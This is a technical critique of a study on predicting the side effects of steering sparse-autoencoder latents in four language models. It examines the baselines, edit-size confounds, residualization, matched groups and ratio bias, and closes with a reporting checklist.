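Edits of equal norm can push some latents further from their usual strength than others. Steering every latent at the median norm of the most frequent tenth of Noël's latents would push a typical latent from the rarest tenth to four times its usual strength. At that strength, the model may respond in ways it never does on ordinary text.

An edit with a realistic norm can still be unnatural if it ignores relationships between latents, as steering one latent alone does. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved hidden states towards artificial combinations of latents. The model's response was closer to its response to real hidden states when the combinations preserved these relationships.

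Setting each latent to the same multiple of its usual activation would be more natural, but the edits would again differ in size. The choice depends on whether the claim is about the latent's direction or its effect at its usual strength.

For the 300 latents, dividing KL divergence by the squared norm of the edit reduced the metric's correlation with the outcome from 0.70 at natural strength to zero. If KL divergence grows with the square of the norm, giving every edit the same norm would have the same effect on the correlations.

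## Checking a published claim step by step

Steering every latent at the same strength gives edits of equal norm only if all the decoder directions have the same length, which is true of three of the four models in Duan's study of steering side effects. The study also uses baselines, held-out prediction, residualization, a ratio and matched groups, and its appendices give enough figures to check each of them. An auditor first identifies what the researcher claims, then checks which baselines they fitted, what they controlled for and what they matched, because the claim determines whether those choices were right.

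### The claim and the design

Engineers usually discover the side effects of steering only by running the intervention many times. Duan's prediction claim is that statistics calculated beforehand, with little compute, predict these side effects better than activation frequency or magnitude does. Duan also claims that these statistics still predict side effects after adjusting for magnitude, and that ranking latents by their predicted side effects finds latents that steer more cleanly. Duan does not claim that any one property governs side effects in every model, and the best single predictor differed between models.

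The study covers 300 latents in each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Duan added each latent's direction, with α = 1, at the last token of 48-token passages. These included passages that activated the latent strongly, passages that activated it weakly or not at all, and random passages. Stability is the average cosine similarity between the change in the logits in one passage and the mean change over all passages. A signed version penalizes opposite effects, while an absolute version ignores the sign. The study reports collateral both as a raw count of disturbed latents and as that count divided by the size of the change in the logits.

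The predictors describe the latent's encoder and decoder vectors, its activations, the other latents that activate with it, and its direct effect on the logits. Duan fitted a ridge regression, a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients to limit overfitting, and used five-fold cross-validation. The score is the rank correlation between predicted and measured outcomes on held-out latents. The predictors excluding activation magnitude scored higher than magnitude alone. Averaged over eight outcomes, the difference was 0.249 in GPT-2, 0.299 in Pythia, 0.182 in Gemma and 0.386 in Llama.

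### What the average gains contain

These averages give stability a lot of weight. Outside Llama, four of the eight outcomes are versions of stability, and in Pythia the signed and absolute versions have identical scores. The eight outcomes also leave out collateral divided by effect size, which Duan names as the primary collateral measure. Only the Llama results include it, with a score of 0.474 compared with 0.230 for magnitude.

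Llama's eight outcomes also include the size of the change in the logits, which is the effect of steering rather than a side effect. This outcome has the largest gain, 0.650, and without it Llama's average falls to 0.348. On the five outcomes that all four models share, the average gains are 0.224, 0.301, 0.162 and 0.424, in the same order of models, so Llama's lead does not depend on its having different outcomes from the other models.

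Some of the gains come from baselines that did worse than chance. For absolute stability in Gemma, magnitude scored −0.181 and the other predictors scored 0.028. The reported gain is 0.208, although neither prediction is useful. It is fairer to treat a negative baseline as zero, since anyone could ignore a predictor that ranks latents in the wrong order.

The headline comparison also makes the two sets of predictors compete, whereas incremental value requires adding one to the other. The appendix makes this possible for three models, because it gives scores for all the predictors together:

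| Average gain over magnitude | GPT-2 | Pythia | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 0.249 | 0.299 | 0.182 | 0.386 |
| Negative baselines set to zero | 0.248 | 0.299 | 0.137 | 0.353 |
| Other predictors added to magnitude | 0.266 | 0.303 | 0.180 | not reported |

The claim holds up well here. Duan gives no confidence intervals for the gains, but a rank correlation from 300 latents has a standard error of about 0.06. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the typical gain in GPT-2 or Pythia, though it could plausibly explain some of Gemma's gains, such as 0.088 for the raw collateral count.

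### How strong the magnitude baseline was

The size of the edit in this study does not depend on natural activation, so activation magnitude is not automatically linked to the outcome. A metric can therefore outperform magnitude more easily here than it could in an ablation study.

Noise may have weakened the baseline further. Duan defines a latent's activation at the last token of each of 2,048 passages, and GPT-2's latents fired on an average of 0.9% of these, or about 18 passages. By the approximation used earlier for log magnitude, an average over 18 activations has a reliability of 0.87, and reliability would be lower for rarer latents. Statistics computed from the SAE's weights have no sampling error, so the comparison favours them and can inflate the gain.

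The regression also seems to predict poorly when activations are extreme. In one GPT-2 test, adding the magnitude statistics raised the rank correlation from 0.555 to 0.585 but lowered R² from 0.41 to −91.8, while the average absolute error only doubled, from 0.041 to 0.081. A single latent whose predicted stability was off by about 11, on a scale that ends at 1, would produce this pattern. The likely cause is an extreme value in one of the magnitude statistics. Such values can also weaken a baseline that uses magnitude alone, and taking logarithms first might have made that baseline stronger.

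### The predictor that sets the edit's size

The set "without activation magnitude" leaves out activation strength but keeps the geometry statistics. Duan defines five of these: the length of the decoder direction (the decoder norm), the length of the encoder vector, the angle between the two, and two measures of how close the direction lies to its neighbours. Llama's geometry set has five predictors, so it almost certainly includes the decoder norm, which is itself a measure of size.

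With α = 1, the perturbation norm equals the decoder norm. This norm does not vary across latents in GPT-2, Pythia or Gemma, so it cannot explain the results there. In Llama, its standard deviation is 26% of its mean, so the perturbation for a latent one standard deviation above the mean is 1.7 times as large as the perturbation for a latent one standard deviation below it.

In Llama, the decoder norm has a correlation of 0.727 with what Duan calls intervention magnitude, which the appendix shows is the size of the change in the logits caused by the edit. The norm's correlation with the size of the edit itself is 1 by definition. Two of the direct-logit statistics also grow in proportion to the norm, so removing only the norm from the predictors would still leave information about edit size in them.

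A longer edit pushes more latents past the fixed threshold of 0.05, which can inflate Llama's results for collateral. The decoder norm alone correlates at 0.414 with the raw count. The full set without magnitude scores 0.631, so it probably captures more than edit size, but Duan did not fit a baseline with only the decoder norm to show how much more.

The bias is less certain for stability, because making a small edit longer should not change the direction of its effect. When Duan varied α from 0.5 to 2 in GPT-2, the average stability of one group of latents stayed between 0.603 and 0.604. In Llama, however, decoder norm has a correlation of 0.366 with signed stability. The norm may vary with some other property of the direction, or numerical noise may obscure the effects of the shortest edits.

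Gemma has a similar problem because its best single predictor of signed stability is the length of the encoder vector, with a correlation of 0.350. An SAE computes a latent's activation from the product of its encoder vector and the hidden state, so a longer encoder vector tends to produce stronger activations. The set of predictors without magnitude may therefore still contain some information about magnitude.

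### What the robustness check controlled for

To test whether the predictors merely track magnitude, Duan regressed stability on the size of the change in the logits, the intervention value, and the latent's natural activation, then predicted the residual. The intervention value, α, is 1 for every latent, so controlling for it does nothing. In Llama, Duan needed to control for α times the decoder norm, which varies.

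These are the scores of the set without magnitude before and after the adjustment:

| Outcome | GPT-2 | Pythia | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed stability | 0.554 | 0.590 | 0.396 | 0.447 |
| Signed stability, adjusted | 0.556 | 0.490 | 0.237 | 0.366 |
| Absolute stability | 0.552 | 0.590 | 0.028 | 0.358 |
| Absolute stability, adjusted | 0.555 | 0.490 | 0.008 | 0.290 |

Duan concludes that the signal remains in every model except Gemma. Gemma's adjusted predictions have an R² of −0.171 for signed stability and −0.154 for absolute stability, so they are less accurate than predicting the average for every latent.

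The adjustment changes only the outcome. This can hide a real relation when there is one predictor, and can distort results in either direction when there are many correlated predictors. In Pythia, the geometry predictors improved from 0.389 to 0.499 after the adjustment. This may be legitimate suppression, but it shows that the check was not simply a harder version of the original test.

Controlling for the size of the change in the logits is harder to defend, because steering produces that change. Suppose that in Llama the decoder norm has no relation to stability, but latents with larger effects are more stable for some other reason, with a correlation of 0.3. The decoder norm correlates with effect size at 0.727, so after the adjustment it would correlate with the residual at

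−0.3 × 0.727/√(1 − 0.3²) = −0.23

A regression could learn this negative slope and score about 0.23 on held-out latents, even though the norm does not predict unadjusted stability. The control can also lower the score by removing part of what the predictors got right. Llama's adjusted score of 0.366 therefore cannot be treated as a lower bound on what the predictors add.

For Llama, Duan also notes that frequency and magnitude had negative scores after the adjustment. Magnitude was likely to do badly, because the adjustment had already removed natural activation from the outcome. The check also covers only stability, although collateral depends more directly on edit size.

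### The held-out groups

The best part of the study is a separate test on latents and passages not used to train the regression. Duan trained the regression to predict a combined score, which is higher for latents with high stability and low collateral per unit of effect, then ranked the held-out latents. Duan kept only those in the middle range of predicted effect size and compared the top of the ranking (clean) with the bottom (messy). Filtering on predicted effect avoids using steering results to select latents, and Duan reports in the appendix whether the actual effects were similar.

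The p-values below use the Holm correction, which raises them to account for the eight main comparisons. The GPT-2 ranking used only geometry, while the other rankings used the full set except magnitude.

| Clean / messy | GPT-2 | Pythia | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents per group | 32 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Absolute stability | 0.610 / 0.538 | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.174 / 0.214 | 0.220 / 0.212 |
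| Corrected p-value | 0.00003 | below 0.000001 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Collateral per unit of effect | 3.49 / 4.01 | 0.682 / 0.707 | 0.433 / 0.450 | 0.209 / 0.281 |
| Corrected p-value | 0.079 | 0.62 | 0.009 | 0.0008 |
| Size of effect on logits | 3.52 / 3.80 | 37.6 / 32.9 | 34.2 / 33.7 | 12.82 / 12.85 |

Duan treats the effect sizes as balanced in GPT-2 (p = 0.118) and Llama (p = 0.742). With groups this small, a non-significant difference can still be large. If effect sizes are roughly normal, GPT-2's p-value corresponds to a standardized difference of about 0.4, above the usual limit of 0.25. Llama's corresponds to about 0.1. Pythia's groups were clearly unbalanced, as Duan acknowledges. Imbalance matters less for stability, which barely changed when Duan varied the strength in GPT-2.

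For an engineer, the practical question is whether screening beats picking latents at random. In GPT-2 and Pythia, the clean groups were significantly more stable than random controls (p = 0.004 and p = 0.0000001, before correction). In Gemma, collateral per unit of effect was 0.433 for the clean group and 0.434 for the random one. The significant result in the table is therefore due to an unusually bad messy group, and on this measure screening helped only by excluding bad latents.

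Gemma's clean latents had higher signed stability than random ones (0.096 against 0.071, p = 0.006 before correction), and latents ranked by geometry alone also beat random ones (p = 0.00003). But Duan's main measure for this test was absolute stability, on which the clean group did no better than the random one (0.174 against 0.201). The signed scores are also very low. If steering had moved the logits in an unrelated direction in each of n passages, the score would still be about 1/√n, because each passage is included in the average it is compared with. That is 0.06 for 256 passages, the number listed for Gemma's test. Measuring stability separately on two halves of the passages would show how much of the variation between latents is reliable.

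None of the rankings used magnitude or frequency alone. The test shows that screening can work, but not that it works better with these predictors than with a latent's natural activation.

### Collateral divided by effect

Dividing the collateral count by the size of the change in the logits removes the influence of effect size only if the count grows in proportion to that change. The ratio would then stay the same at different edit strengths. In the GPT-2 experiment, however, raising the strength α from 0.5 to 1 increased the clean group's ratio from 0.76 to 1.71. If the change in the logits doubled, as it should for a small edit, the count must have risen about 4.5 times.

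At these strengths, the ratio therefore makes latents with smaller effects look cleaner. GPT-2's clean group had effects 8% smaller than the messy group's. If the count grows with effect size across latents as it grew with strength, that gap would lower the clean group's ratio by about 9%, compared with the observed difference of 13%. The estimate is rough, partly because the ratio at α = 1 was 1.71 in this experiment but 3.49 in the main test of the same latents. It still casts doubt on GPT-2's collateral result, which had already missed significance after the Holm correction.

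The bias can reverse when effects are large, because the count of disturbed latents cannot exceed the number that Duan monitors, while the effect size in the denominator can keep growing. Even without that limit, a group with a higher count can have a lower ratio if its effects are also larger. Pythia's clean group disturbed more latents than its messy group (25.9 against 23.3), but its ratio was slightly lower because its effects were 14% larger. In Gemma, the clean group's larger effects account for about 40% of the small difference in the ratio.

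The Llama result does not have this problem, because the two groups had almost equal effects and the clean group's ratio was still 26% lower. But edits with equal effects on the logits can differ in size. If the clean latents had shorter decoder directions that moved the logits efficiently, they would disturb fewer latents partly because the edits were smaller. This may not matter to an engineer who wants a given effect with few side effects, but to support a claim about the directions themselves, Duan would need to report the decoder norms of the two groups.

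The Llama result also weakened in a wider SAE with 128,000 latents. The clean group still had the lower ratio, 0.248 against 0.293, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.088).

### Which conclusions stand

There is good evidence that statistics other than natural activation help predict steering stability in GPT-2 and Pythia. Edit size is constant in both models, adding these statistics to magnitude improves the scores, and the held-out groups differ clearly in stability. A better magnitude baseline might reduce the gains, but only a much better one could remove them.

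The Llama collateral result holds up as a practical finding for one SAE, since the clean group had fewer side effects for the same effect on the logits. It is still unclear how much of Llama's predictive gain is not explained by edit size. The Gemma results give some evidence that signed stability is predictable and that screened latents have slightly more of it than random ones. But Gemma's clean latents were no better than random ones on the two main screening measures, absolute stability and collateral per unit of effect. The GPT-2 collateral result needs a larger, better-balanced sample.

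Most of the open questions can be answered with the existing experimental design. For Llama, the baseline should include the decoder norm, activation frequency and the logarithm of activation magnitude. The other predictors should then be added in a nested comparison, with an interval reported for the gain. Duan released the code but not the result files, so another researcher would first have to repeat the steering runs. When repeating them, it would be better to scale Llama's directions to length one before steering and before computing the predictors, which removes differences in edit size.

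Collateral needs a new measurement, because dividing by effect size does not hold effect size fixed. One could choose α for each latent so that they all change the logits by the same amount, then count the disturbed latents. In their work on steering strength, Khan and colleagues plan a similar test that measures side effects both at the lowest strength that achieves a target behaviour and at a shared strength of 1.

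The two measurements could give different results for crowded latents, whose directions have close neighbours. Duan found that crowding in GPT-2 has a correlation of 0.466 with the raw collateral count when every latent is steered at the same strength. But Khan and colleagues found that crowded latents in Gemma tend to need less strength. If the same is true in GPT-2, an engineer would use less strength on them, and some of their extra side effects would disappear.

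### A reporting checklist

A paper that claims a metric predicts more than size should:

1. State whether the claim is about prediction, latents of equal size, or a cause.
2. List every predictor in every set, and identify those that depend on activation strength or edit size.
3. Report the perturbation norm of each edit, including any variation in decoder norm.
4. Fit the strongest practical baseline from the size variables, then add the metric to it and give an interval for the gain.
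5. Report each outcome separately before averaging, and use the same outcomes for every model.
6. Justify each control, especially one that the intervention itself affects, and check that it varies.
7. Show how any ratio changes when the strength of the edit changes, and report its numerator and denominator.
8. Give standardized differences for matched groups, and compare the selected latents with random ones and with latents selected by size alone.
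9. Release the measurements for each latent, so that others can test a different baseline without repeating the interventions.
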